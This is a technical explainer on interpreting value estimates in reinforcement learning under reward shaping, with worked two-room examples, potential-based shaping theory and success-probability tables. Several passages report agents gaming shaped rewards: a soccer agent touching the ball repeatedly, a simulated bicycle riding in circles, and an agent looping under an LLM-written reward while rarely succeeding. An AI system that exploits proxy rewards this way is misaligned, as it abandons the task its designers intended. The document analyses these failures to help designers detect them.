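# Interpretability of value estimates under reward shaping in reinforcement learning

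## Value estimates, reward shaping and why they are hard to read together

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and learns to favour the actions that bring in more of them. Many agents also learn value estimates, which predict how much reward is still to come. Designers often use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to the one that expresses the task, to help agents learn faster. The value estimates then predict the task reward and the extra rewards together, which makes it harder to tell from them how the task is going.

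*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a square island where a robot can go north, south, east or west and has to reach a green position. The researchers drafted two possible answers to why the robot moved east. One was that the move has a Q-value (a value estimate for a single action) of −0.411, and the other was that it has a 65.6% probability of reaching the green position. When people rated answers of both kinds, non-experts much preferred the percentages.

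A listener learns little from hearing that the Q-value of moving east is −0.411. East may still be the best move available, but the listener can't tell without the Q-values of the other three moves. Relating the number to the task also requires knowing what the designers rewarded and punished, and by how much. The percentage is easier to interpret because it runs from 0 to 100% in every task, and a bystander can watch whether the robot reaches the green position. But the listener still doesn't learn how long the trip will take, or how the robot will behave after this first step, although the probability depends on that behavior.

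The same paper includes more such pairs from the island, a robot walking through rooms towards a table, and a robot arm sorting coloured objects.

| Task | Move | Q-value | Stated probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island | east, from one square | −0.411 | 65.6% |
| Island | east, from another square | −0.998 | 0% |
| Island | south, from that other square | 0.181 | 73.6% |
| Rooms | right | 0.621 | 89.7% |
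| Rooms | left | 0.744 | 95.8% |
| Sorting arm | left | 0.161 | 38.4% |
| Sorting arm | right | 0.237 | 55.1% |
| Sorting arm | grab an object | 0.465 | 60.8% |

Within each task the two columns rise together, though unevenly. For the arm, an increase from 0.161 to 0.237 adds almost 17 percentage points, while the much larger increase from 0.237 to 0.465 adds fewer than 6. Between tasks, a higher value can go with worse odds. The odds are better for −0.411 on the island than for 0.465 at the sorting table.

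### What the numbers are

A state is the situation the agent is in, such as a square on the island. An action is one of the moves open to it there. The policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance. From any moment t onward, the rewards r that the agent collects add up to the return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next move, 0.9 one move later and 0.81 two moves later.

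Value estimates are predictions of the return. They come in two versions, which Murphy (2024) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows π. V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Both depend on the policy, so the value of a state can change if the policy changes. The critic is the part of a learning system that estimates these values.

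The agent doesn't know the true averages and has to learn them from experience. A common method is the temporal-difference update, which in one standard form (SARSA) reads:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

After taking action a in state s, the agent receives reward r, lands in a new state s′ and picks its next action a′. It can now make a slightly better informed guess about the return by adding the discounted estimate for s′ and a′ to r. The term in square brackets is the gap between this guess and the old estimate, and the learning rate α determines how much of the gap the agent closes. The formula's only information about the outside world is the reward and the states visited, so whatever a designer puts into r ends up in Q, whether or not it has anything to do with finishing the task.

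### Two rooms

Suppose a robot in room A must pass through room B to reach its goal. Each step forward succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the attempt in failure. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot can only move forward, so V and Q are equal.

From room B the robot succeeds with probability 0.9. The reward comes on that very move, without any discount, and so the value is

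V(B) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

From room A both steps have to work, which makes the probability of success 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value is lower, because the reward now comes one move later:

V(A) = 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × V(B)) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

The value in room B happens to equal the chance of success, but the value in room A doesn't, even though the reward is simple and hasn't been shaped. Someone who knows γ and the number of steps can undo the discount in room A by dividing 0.729 by 0.9, which gives 0.81. Without that information, 0.729 could mean a 72.9% chance of succeeding on the next move or a certain success after three steps of delay, since 0.9³ is also 0.729.

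### Why designers don't leave the reward alone

The reward of 1 for reaching the goal is the task reward, which expresses the task itself. A designer can also record a separate success flag, which is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. In the two rooms, the flag and the task reward take the same values, but the agent learns its behaviour from the reward, while the flag can just be a record of what happened.

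A task reward of this sort is sparse, meaning it is 0 almost everywhere. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such tasks as inherently hard to solve efficiently, because the agent gets little feedback while it explores. For example, if a route needs ten correct moves in a row and an untrained agent picks among four moves at random, it will find the goal about once in a million attempts, and until then every attempt earns the same reward of 0.

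Even after a success, the estimates catch up slowly. Suppose the estimates for both rooms start at 0 and α = 0.3. If the robot reaches the goal on its first attempt, V(B) rises to 0.3, but V(A) stays at 0 because the estimate for room B was still 0 when the robot moved there. After the second attempt also succeeds, V(B) is 0.51 and V(A) is only 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081. On a route of fifty rooms, the estimate for the starting room would not change until the fiftieth success. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) addresses this problem by using a handful of successful demonstrations to give the estimates a better start.

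In reward shaping, the more familiar remedy, the designer adds a term F to the task reward r, and the agent trains on the sum, r + F, called the shaped reward. Shaping can change the agent's behavior in unwanted ways. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. But the agent's value estimates are just as hard to read when it behaves exactly as the designer hoped.

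The sorting arm can have the same value whether it is certain to succeed or certain to fail. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, trained it in simulation to move six objects from a central table onto two side tables. The reward was 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, for a total of 3 in a perfect run. Misplacing an object gave a reward of −1 and ended the attempt, and each step after the eighteenth gave −0.01, to encourage the arm to finish soon. Without discounting, an arm that holds its last object and is certain to place it correctly has a value of 1. So does an arm that has not yet started and is certain to sort five objects quickly and then misplace the sixth, because 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.

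### The tension

In the 2020 paper, Cruz and colleagues say that Q-values have meaning in the domain of the reward function, but not necessarily in the domain of the problem. Their illustration pairs a Q-value of −0.181 with a probability of 73.6%, while the later island example pairs the same probability with a Q-value of 0.181. One of the two signs may be a mistake. Few readers would notice a wrong sign on a Q-value, but anyone would notice a probability of −73.6%.

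Designers want a reward that the agent can learn from, and the people around the agent want a number they can understand. A reward of 1 for success is easy to understand, but it is often hard to learn from. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) illustrate both points in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained a small language model to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool, and varied only the reward. One version gave 1 for an answer that matched the reference word for word and 0 otherwise. Another gave partial credit for overlapping words. A further version also gave partial credit, and gave 0.1 for answers that had the right format but no words in common with the reference.

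Early in training, the model got between 4.5 and 4.8% of answers exactly right under all three rewards, but the average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. Anyone comparing only the reward curves would have thought one model was doing two and a half times as well as another. The training method has no critic, so these are averages of the reward itself, but a critic trained on the same rewards would have been trained to predict those inflated totals.

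Only the all-or-nothing reward can be read directly as a success rate, but the model learned least from it. At the longest training length shared by all runs, it led to exact matches on 27.1% of held-out questions, compared with 30.5% and 30.7% for the rewards with partial credit. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that this is because the method learns by comparing five attempts at the same question, and there is nothing to compare if all five earn 0. They did not log the quantity that would test this explanation, and the evidence comes from one small model and three random seeds per reward. The gap shrank with longer training, so part of it may be a slow start. They also cite an experiment on larger models in which partial credit did worse than exact match. These results don't show that models always learn poorly from sparse rewards, but a designer whose model does has a good reason to shape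 the reward.

A shaped or negative value can still be interpreted in principle. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), a paper on a robot model that learns from experience, sets the reward to −1 for every step, 0 for a successful ending and a large penalty for a failed one, so that the value corresponds to the number of steps left until success. A reader who knows this can take −40 to mean about forty steps to go, as long as failure is unlikely. When failure is a real possibility, the value is more ambiguous. With a penalty of 1,000, a value of −100 could mean a hundred steps with no risk of failing, or ten steps with a 9% risk.

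*Learning to Fold* (2026), on a garment-folding robot, describes another case where the value is easy to interpret. The robot earns rewards at checkpoints, and the total over an attempt is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The value is therefore the probability of success minus the reward already collected. A robot that has collected 0.5 and has a 40% chance of finishing has a value of −0.1. Its chances look worse than they are, but a reader who knows about the 0.5 can add it back to get 40%. In both papers the reward has a simple structure, which the reader has to know to interpret the value. The sorting arm's rewards don't allow such a simple correction.

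### Four responses

A designer can make value estimates easier to interpret under reward shaping in several ways. One is to remove the shaping from the value, which is feasible for potential-based shaping. This form of shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and leaves the optimal policies unchanged (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*). Another is to transform the value, as Cruz and colleagues do when they pass a Q-value through a logarithmic formula and read the result as an estimated probability of success. The designer can also learn a separate value estimate for each reward term, which separates the shaping rewards from the task reward. Finally, the designer can train a second table or network on the success flag to predict success, while the agent still uses the Q-values to choose its actions.

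Cruz and colleagues point out that keeping the chance of success in a separate table lets the reward take any form, including a shaped one, because nobody has to read the reward. However, the number people read is then not the one that drove the agent's choice. An agent can prefer a move for its shaping bonuses while the table correctly shows that another move had a better chance of success.

Some recent methods learn to predict success separately to improve agents' training rather than to explain their behavior. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares an ordinary critic with a standalone success model. Both have the same target in theory, because the reward comes only at the end and γ is 1, but the standalone model estimated success more accurately. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) adds a direct success signal to the critic of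 a language-model agent, after finding that the critic's estimates get worse the further a decision is from the final outcome.

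## Theory: what shaping does to the numbers

Potential-based shaping changes the value of each state by an amount the designer knows. Anyone who has the potential can therefore calculate the value without shaping. Most other kinds of shaping change values by an amount that depends on how the agent behaves, so the change is much harder to remove.

### Why the shaping terms cancel

A potential Φ gives each state a score, usually a rough guess at how promising it is. Ng and colleagues showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals. When the agent moves from state s to s′, the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward.

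Suppose the agent starts in s₀, passes through s₁ and s₂, and stops in s₃. With discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks towards 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits.

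Every run from s₀ therefore earns exactly Φ(s₀) less than it would have earned without shaping, whether it succeeds or fails and however long it takes. The same must hold for the average over all runs, which is the value. With a prime to mark the shaped values,

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping also changes the Q-value by Φ(s), whatever the action, because the agent is already in s when it chooses. Both identities hold for any policy, as long as the policy is the same on both sides. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) derives the second identity differently for optimal policies, by showing that Q − Φ solves the equation that optimal shaped Q-values must satisfy.

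### What survives and what doesn't

Potential-based shaping shifts all Q-values in a state by the same amount, so their order and the differences between them don't change. Suppose the actions east and north have Q-values of 0.8 and 0.5 in a state with a potential of 0.6. Their shaped Q-values are 0.2 and −0.1, which still differ by 0.3. The explanation "east is worth 0.3 more than north" therefore remains true after shaping, but "east is worth 0.8" does not.

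The absolute level of a value matters whenever someone compares it with a fixed number, for example in a rule that calls a human operator if the value drops below 0.2. Many descriptions treat adding a constant to the whole potential as harmless, but Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that even this affects such comparisons. Comparisons between states are also unsafe, because shaping subtracts each state's own Φ from its value.

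In the two-room task from the introduction, where γ and the chance of success at each step are both 0.9, the unshaped values are 0.729 in room A and 0.9 in room B. A designer who wants to encourage progress might set the potential to minus the number of steps left, so that Φ(A) = −2 and Φ(B) = −1, with 0 at the goal and at every failure. The shaped rewards are

- from A to B: 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1
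- from A to failure: 0 + 2 = 2
- from B to the goal: 1 + 0 + 1 = 2
- from B to failure: 0 + 1 = 1

and the shaped values are

V′(B) = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

V′(A) = 0.9 × (1.1 + 0.9 × 1.9) + 0.1 × 2 = 2.729

The room nearer the goal now has the lower value. The individual rewards are just as misleading, since failing in room A earns a reward of 2 and moving on to room B earns only 1.1. Moving on is still better because the robot can expect another 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 from room B, for a total of 2.81. That is 0.81 more than failing, the same gap as without shaping.

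Adding the potential back gives 2.729 − 2 = 0.729 and 1.9 − 1 = 0.9. These values are still discounted, so the value in room A remains below the 81% chance of success.

Other potentials distort the same two values in other ways:

| Potential (A, B) | Shaped value in A | Shaped value in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Minus the steps left (−2, −1) | 2.729 | 1.9 |
| The same, lowered by 1 (−3, −2) | 3.729 | 2.9 |
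| The unshaped value (0.729, 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the kind of adjustment used in the third row. It adds a constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except end states, so that the shaping rewards suit the agent's initial estimates. With γ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, every value rises by 1. With γ = 0.99, the same b would raise every value by 10, although the order of the states by potential would stay the same.

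The potential in the last row, where Φ is the value of the best policy, helps the agent most but makes its value estimates hardest for a reader to interpret. The correct shaped value is then 0 in every state, and Parr notes that an agent whose estimates start at 0 has the correct values from the beginning. But a state where success is certain and a state where it is impossible both have a value of 0. If the agent hasn't yet found the best policy, a shaped value of −0.1 means that its current policy is worth 0.1 less than the best one from that state. This may be useful to know, but it doesn't measure how likely the agent is to succeed.

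### Shaping as a starting guess

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two agents that learn from the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at 0. The other receives only the task reward but starts with its estimates for each state at Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that the two agents change their estimates by the same amount after every step. Both updates contain the terms γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s), which come from the reward in the first agent and from the estimates for s′ and s in the second.

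Suppose the robot reaches the goal on its first attempt, and the learning rate is 0.3. The shaped agent's estimates rise from 0 to 0.33 in room A and from 0 to 0.6 in room B. The other agent's estimates rise from −2 to −1.67 in room A and from −1 to −0.4 in room B. In each room, the other agent's estimate equals the shaped agent's estimate plus the potential, and this remains true after every further attempt. The two agents also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, as they do under most common rules for choosing actions.

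Adding the potential back also works during training, but the accuracy of the recovered value depends on the training so far. After one success, the recovered value of room B is −0.4, far from its true value of 0.9.

The proof also suggests that a designer can avoid the problem by starting the estimates at Φ and leaving the reward alone. The agent then learns just as fast, and its values need no correction. Wiewiora recommends this for tasks with discrete states. It is less convenient with a neural network, whose initial outputs are hard to set to chosen values.

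### When adding the potential back fails

The identity V′ = V − Φ holds only if the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. Otherwise, the shaped return of an N-step episode includes an extra term, γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this term changes the best policy. One exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for the two exits are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The exit with no reward therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

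A designer could easily make this mistake with a distance potential. A robot that falls over in room B is still one step from the goal, so a formula based on distance would give that failure a potential of −1 instead of 0. A fall in room A would get −2. The shaped values would then be 2.476 in room A and 1.81 in room B. Adding the potential back would give 0.476 and 0.81 instead of 0.729 and 0.9, and a reader would have no reason to suspect an error.

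Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 at the state where an attempt stops, even if it stops because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it. Bahrpeyma adds that when a program learns the potential, designers have to impose this rule themselves, because learning doesn't guarantee it.

#### Potentials that change during training

Many recent methods revise the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this can leave the optimal policies unchanged. According to Bahrpeyma's restatement of the theorem, each shaping reward has to use the potential in force when the agent leaves s and the one in force when it arrives in s′:

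γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The terms then cancel as before. But the theorem applies to the decision problem, and a reader has only the critic's estimates, which lag behind. Suppose the designer changes the potential of room B from −1 to −0.5. The shaped value should fall from 1.9 to 1.4, but the critic needs new experience to learn this. Until then, adding the new potential to the old estimate gives an unshaped value of 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4, which is clearly wrong because the task never yields more than 1. If the potential had changed to −1.3 instead, the result would have been 0.6, which is also wrong but looks reasonable.

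A replay buffer, a store of past steps that the agent keeps learning from, makes the lag worse. If the stored rewards are left unchanged, the critic learns from a mixture of old potentials, and there is no single Φ to add back. Recomputing both terms of each stored shaping reward with the current potential removes the mixture, and the current Φ becomes the right correction once the critic has caught up. Recomputing only the s′ term breaks the cancellation. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing ways of storing these rewards.

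Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, build such a potential without a human expert. They ask a small vision-language model which of two camera images is closer to the goal, and train the potential on its answers. The potential is 0 at end states and between 0 and 0.9 elsewhere, so that a goal worth 1 always remains attractive. After each round of training, they recompute the rewards in the replay buffer. In simulated robot tasks, the method helped agents learn from fewer attempts.

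Müller and Kudenko rely on the 2012 theorem to claim that shaping preserves the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma isn't convinced, because their description doesn't make clear whether they recompute both parts of each shaping reward. Even if they do, the agent faces a series of slightly different problems, while the theorem covers a single problem with a changing potential. Either way, interpreting the values requires a saved copy of the current potential. Without it, a shaped value of 0.05 could correspond to any unshaped value between 0.05 and 0.95.

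#### Potentials made from the agent's own values

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. The potential then changes with every update, but theory predicts where it settles:

V′(s) = V(s)/(1 + η)

Φ(s) = ηV(s)/(1 + η)

The two add up to V(s). The theorem as printed omits the η in the numerator of the second formula, but the proof includes it, and anyone who adds the potential back needs it. With η = 2, the shaped values of the two rooms are 0.243 and 0.3, a third of the unshaped values. The rooms stay in the right order, unlike with the distance potential, and multiplying by 3 recovers the original values. Multiplying Q-values by 3 would be wrong because shaping doesn't shrink the gaps between actions, so a reader has to add the potential to each Q-value instead.

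Adamczyk and colleagues prove that learning settles at these values only if η is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. In their experiments on 40 Atari games, the best results came with η around 2, about four hundred times that limit, and the typical score rose from 45% to 60% of a human player's. The formulas still describe a consistent solution at that setting, but the proof doesn't guarantee that learning reaches it. Multiplying such an agent's values by 3 and treating the result as the unshaped value would be risky, at least without comparing it with the returns the agent gets.

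#### Errors in the critic

A neural network only approximates the values, and with a large potential its errors can exceed the whole range of the original values. Suppose a robot is 200 steps from its goal and the potential is again minus the number of steps left. The critic has to learn a value between 200 and 201, so a 1% error is about 2. Adding −200 to recover the original value doesn't reduce this error, which is about twice the difference of 1 between certain failure and immediate success.

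Many implementations also rescale the combined reward during training. The critic's output is then in different units from the potential, so a reader has to convert one before adding them.

### Shaping without a potential

For any kind of shaping, the shaped value is the unshaped value plus the expected discounted sum of the bonuses. In potential-based shaping, that sum is always −Φ(s), whatever the agent does. With other bonuses, the sum depends on the policy, and the agent may change its policy to collect more of them.

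Suppose, in a variant of the two-room task, that the step from A to B always works and pays a bonus of 0.5 each time, and that the robot can go back to A for free. The last step to the goal still succeeds with probability 0.9. A robot that goes straight for the goal has a value in room A of

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.31

A robot that walks back and forth for ever collects the bonus on every second move, which is worth

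0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63

With a bonus of 0.5, looping is worth twice as much as finishing. An agent that has learned this task perfectly has a value of 2.63 and a success probability of zero, and its critic is completely accurate. Any bonus above 0.19 makes looping the better choice. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent finishes the task, but its value is 0.91 instead of the 0.81 it would be without the bonus.

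With the distance potential, going forward gives a reward of 1.1 and going back gives −0.8. One full loop returns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38 after discounting, so a cycle can have a positive return even under potential-based shaping. Looping forever has a value of 0.38/(1 − 0.81) = 2, while finishing has a value of 2.81. Adding Φ(A) = −2 to each recovers the unshaped values, 0 for looping and 0.81 for finishing.

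In the classic real case, reported by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, an agent on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for making progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly. Bahrpeyma says this failure motivated the theorem of Ng and colleagues. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any shaping without the potential form there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. Such shaping may still be harmless in a particular environment, as with the bonus of 0.1.

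Language models that write reward functions can make the same mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards for small grid tasks. In one task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward while succeeding in only about 5% of its attempts. With their discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever would have a value of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the reward of 1 for immediate success.

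To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues track the success rate separately from the reward. If the average shaped reward in a trial run is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, their program warns the language model and prompts it to revise the function. This check is sensible, but it can also flag harmless shaping. In the original two-room task with the distance potential, for example, a robot that always fails in room A has a success rate of 0% but gets a shaped return of 2.

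False alarms may have hurt performance in another of their tasks. When they switched the check off, average success rose from 71% to 100%. They suspect that needless warnings had led the model to spoil working reward functions. However, the comparison used only three runs per setting, and average success under the standard settings ranged from 35% to 87% in other experiments on the same task.

Some methods preserve the optimal policies without a fixed potential, but their values are harder to correct. Bahrpeyma's review describes two, both by Forbes and colleagues. In generalized reward matching (2024), the agent can collect many kinds of bonuses, and the method takes them all back by the end of the attempt. Future bonuses therefore offset those already collected, so to correct the values a reader needs a record of the attempt so far as well as the current state. A 2025 method called ADOPS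 adjusts the bonuses to keep the same set of best actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the gaps in value between actions stay the same size. An explanation that one action is worth 0.3 more than another may therefore no longer hold.

### Choosing a potential for the reader

Designers normally choose a potential to help the agent learn. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) chose one to make a reward function easier for people to understand. They were interested in reward functions learned from human demonstrations or preferences, which people may want to check before using them. Such a function can be correct and still be very hard to understand. Since potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are best, they searched for the potential that made the reward as simple as possible, then plotted the result.

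They tried two measures of simplicity. One was the average size of the rewards, which is low when most of them are close to 0. The other was the average change in reward from one step to the next, which is low when the reward varies smoothly. They also tried a logarithmic version of each. They then adjusted the potential iteratively to lower the measure.

The first measure would work well in the two rooms. Under the distance potential, the four possible rewards are 1.1, 2, 2 and 1, with an average size of 1.525. A second round of shaping, with potentials of 2 in room A and 1 in room B, turns them back into 0, 0, 1 and 0. This reduces their average size to 0.25, the lowest average possible with any potential.

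However, the result depends on how much each move counts. If moves are weighted by how often the robot makes them, successes dominate, and the simplest reward gives 0 for success, −0.9 for failing in room A and −1 for failing in room B. The value of room B is then −0.1, or minus the chance of failing there. This is also easy to read, as long as the reader knows that the values now describe failure. Jenner and Gleave gave all moves equal weight in their grid tasks and used sampled moves in their other task.

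One experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square, disguised in turn with three potentials, including a random one. Each time, the method recovered a reward close to the original. It also worked in a second grid, where the reward favoured a particular diagonal path.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. In the grids, rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy afterwards, though the goal square tended to stand out a little more. Rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true one. The method did better on mountain car, a standard control task, where it made the reward curves much simpler but left some noise. When Jenner and Gleave added shaping to the true reward for this task, the method removed it completely. They concluded that the remaining noise in the learned rewards was probably real error, which someone checking a learned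 reward would want to find.

These results come from plots of small tasks and don't show how well people would understand the rewards in practice. In a follow-up the same year, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave described potential-based shaping mathematically as a kind of gradient.

The method can also make an existing critic easier to read without retraining. If a potential Φ simplifies the reward, subtracting Φ(s) from the critic's values gives the values for the simplified reward. But Jenner and Gleave caution that two rewards with the same best policies may not be equally easy to learn from. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

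## Theory: when a prediction is a success probability

Even a value without shaping may not be a probability, as with the discounted 0.729 for room A. A value equals the success probability if four conditions hold:

- The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor is 1, so delay costs nothing.
- Every attempt ends.
- The policy stays the same.

Under these conditions, an attempt returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the average return is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Gao, Zhang and colleagues rely on this in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), where language-model agents in text-based tasks get a final reward of 1 for completing the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, with no discount. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) gives the same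 result for a robot planner, whose value is the probability of reaching a goal state before a failure state, as long as the attempt stops at the first visit to either.

### What happens when a condition fails

With other rewards, a reader can sometimes convert the value into a success probability. The robot in Cruz and colleagues' rooms gets 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving through an exit. Without a discount, if the robot succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves, the value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so an 81% chance of success gives a value of 0.62. The conversion fails once there is a third outcome. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) mention a game with rewards of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A value of 0 could then mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing.

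A discount makes the value depend on how soon success comes as well as how likely it is, which designers may want. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discount to favour earlier arrival at a safe place. It also notes that the discounted and undiscounted values of a policy are above 0 in the same states, so a discounted value of 0 still means that success is impossible.

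A discounted value is also a probability, but of reaching the goal before a random stop. Sutton and colleagues describe discounting as a constant chance, 1 − γ, that everything stops after a step. Suppose the robot's battery dies with probability 0.1 between the two rooms. Its chance of reaching the goal from room A is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which is exactly the discounted value. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) makes the same connection for a broad class of control problems, where maximizing a discounted value means maximizing the chance of reaching a target before a random deadline. If the robot's battery is reliable, however, the discounted value understates its chance of reaching the goal.

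A time limit ensures that every attempt ends, but the value then becomes the chance of success within the limit, which depends on how many steps are left. Gao and colleagues include a step counter in the text that their critic reads. Without one, a critic has to give the same estimate for an agent with 39 steps left and an agent with one.

The policy matters because a skilled agent can be likely to succeed from a state where a beginner has almost no chance. An estimate of 60% halfway through training is the predicted chance of success if the agent stopped learning at that point.

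### A second table for success

Few shaped rewards meet these conditions, and an agent may need a discount to learn well. Cruz and colleagues therefore keep the Q-values as they are and learn the success probability in a second table. They call its entries P-values, which are unrelated to the p-values of statistics.

The agent chooses its actions from the Q-values, with some randomness so that it keeps exploring. After each move from s to s′, it picks its next action a′ and updates its Q-value as usual. It then updates the second table:

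P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

This is the SARSA update with γ = 1 and the success flag φ in place of the reward. At the end of an attempt there is no next action, so P(s′, a′) counts as 0.

In the two rooms, the entries grow much like the value estimates in the introduction, but without the discount. With more attempts, they approach the true chances of success, which are 0.9 for room B and 0.81 for room A.

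The entries don't settle at their true values if the learning rate stays at 0.3, the rate that Cruz and colleagues used in their navigation task. If the entry for room B is exactly 0.9 and the robot then fails once, the entry drops to 0.63. In the long run, it typically differs from the true value by about 0.13. A designer can reduce this noise by lowering the learning rate over time.

The entries stay between 0 and 1 if they start there, because each update moves an entry part of the way towards 0, 1 or another entry. This requires the flag to be 1 at most once per attempt. If the sorting arm's flag were 1 for each object it sorted, the table would predict the number of objects sorted instead of a probability. For large tasks, Cruz and colleagues suggest using a second neural network instead of a table, but a network can output numbers below 0 or above 1 unless its designer restricts them.

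The agent never uses the P-values to choose its actions, so shaping the reward doesn't change what they mean. It can still change the numbers, since an agent with a different reward may behave differently and succeed more or less often.

### Learning from the next prediction or from the outcome

The P-table uses bootstrapping, which means it learns from its own next prediction. A simpler method is to wait until the attempt ends, label every step with the outcome, and train a classifier on the labels.

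In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) illustrated the difference between bootstrapping and learning from outcomes with a weather forecaster who predicts on Monday a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. A forecaster who bootstraps immediately raises the prediction for days like that Monday, while one who learns from outcomes has to wait until Saturday, then raises or lowers the prediction depending on whether it rained.

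Bootstrapping can also give more accurate estimates from the same data. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, give the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to one checkout page. Suppose 1,000 visitors see each version, 5% of them go to the checkout, and 10% of those buy something. Each version then leads to only about five sales, so an estimate of its sales rate from those sales alone is typically off by about 45%. Bootstrapping instead multiplies the version's own click rate, based on about 50 clicks, by a purchase rate based on all 5,000 checkout visits, which reduces the typical error to about 14%.

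The gain from bootstrapping depends on different routes leading through the same states. The two-room example has no such gain because the robot can only enter room B from room A. If 90 of 100 attempts reach room B and 81 of these reach the goal, averaging the outcomes gives 81/100 for room A. A bootstrapped estimate fitted to the same data gives 90/100 × 81/90, which is also 81/100.

Bootstrapping can also introduce an error that more data doesn't remove. If one version of the page tricks people into clicking, those people may buy less often at the checkout, and the shared purchase rate will make that version look better than it is. The same can happen with a robot whose state omits something important, such as a weak grip on an object. A classifier trained on outcomes avoids this error at the starting page because it never uses the shared rate.

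*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of training on robot policies. Bootstrapping gave the more accurate success probabilities in most cases.

### Other questions a value can answer

A success predictor is an example of a general value function, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011. General value functions extend ordinary value functions, which predict the agent's reward, to any signal the designer chooses. The designer specifies a policy, a reward for each step, a reward for the end, and a rule for when the prediction stops, none of which has to match the task the agent is learning.

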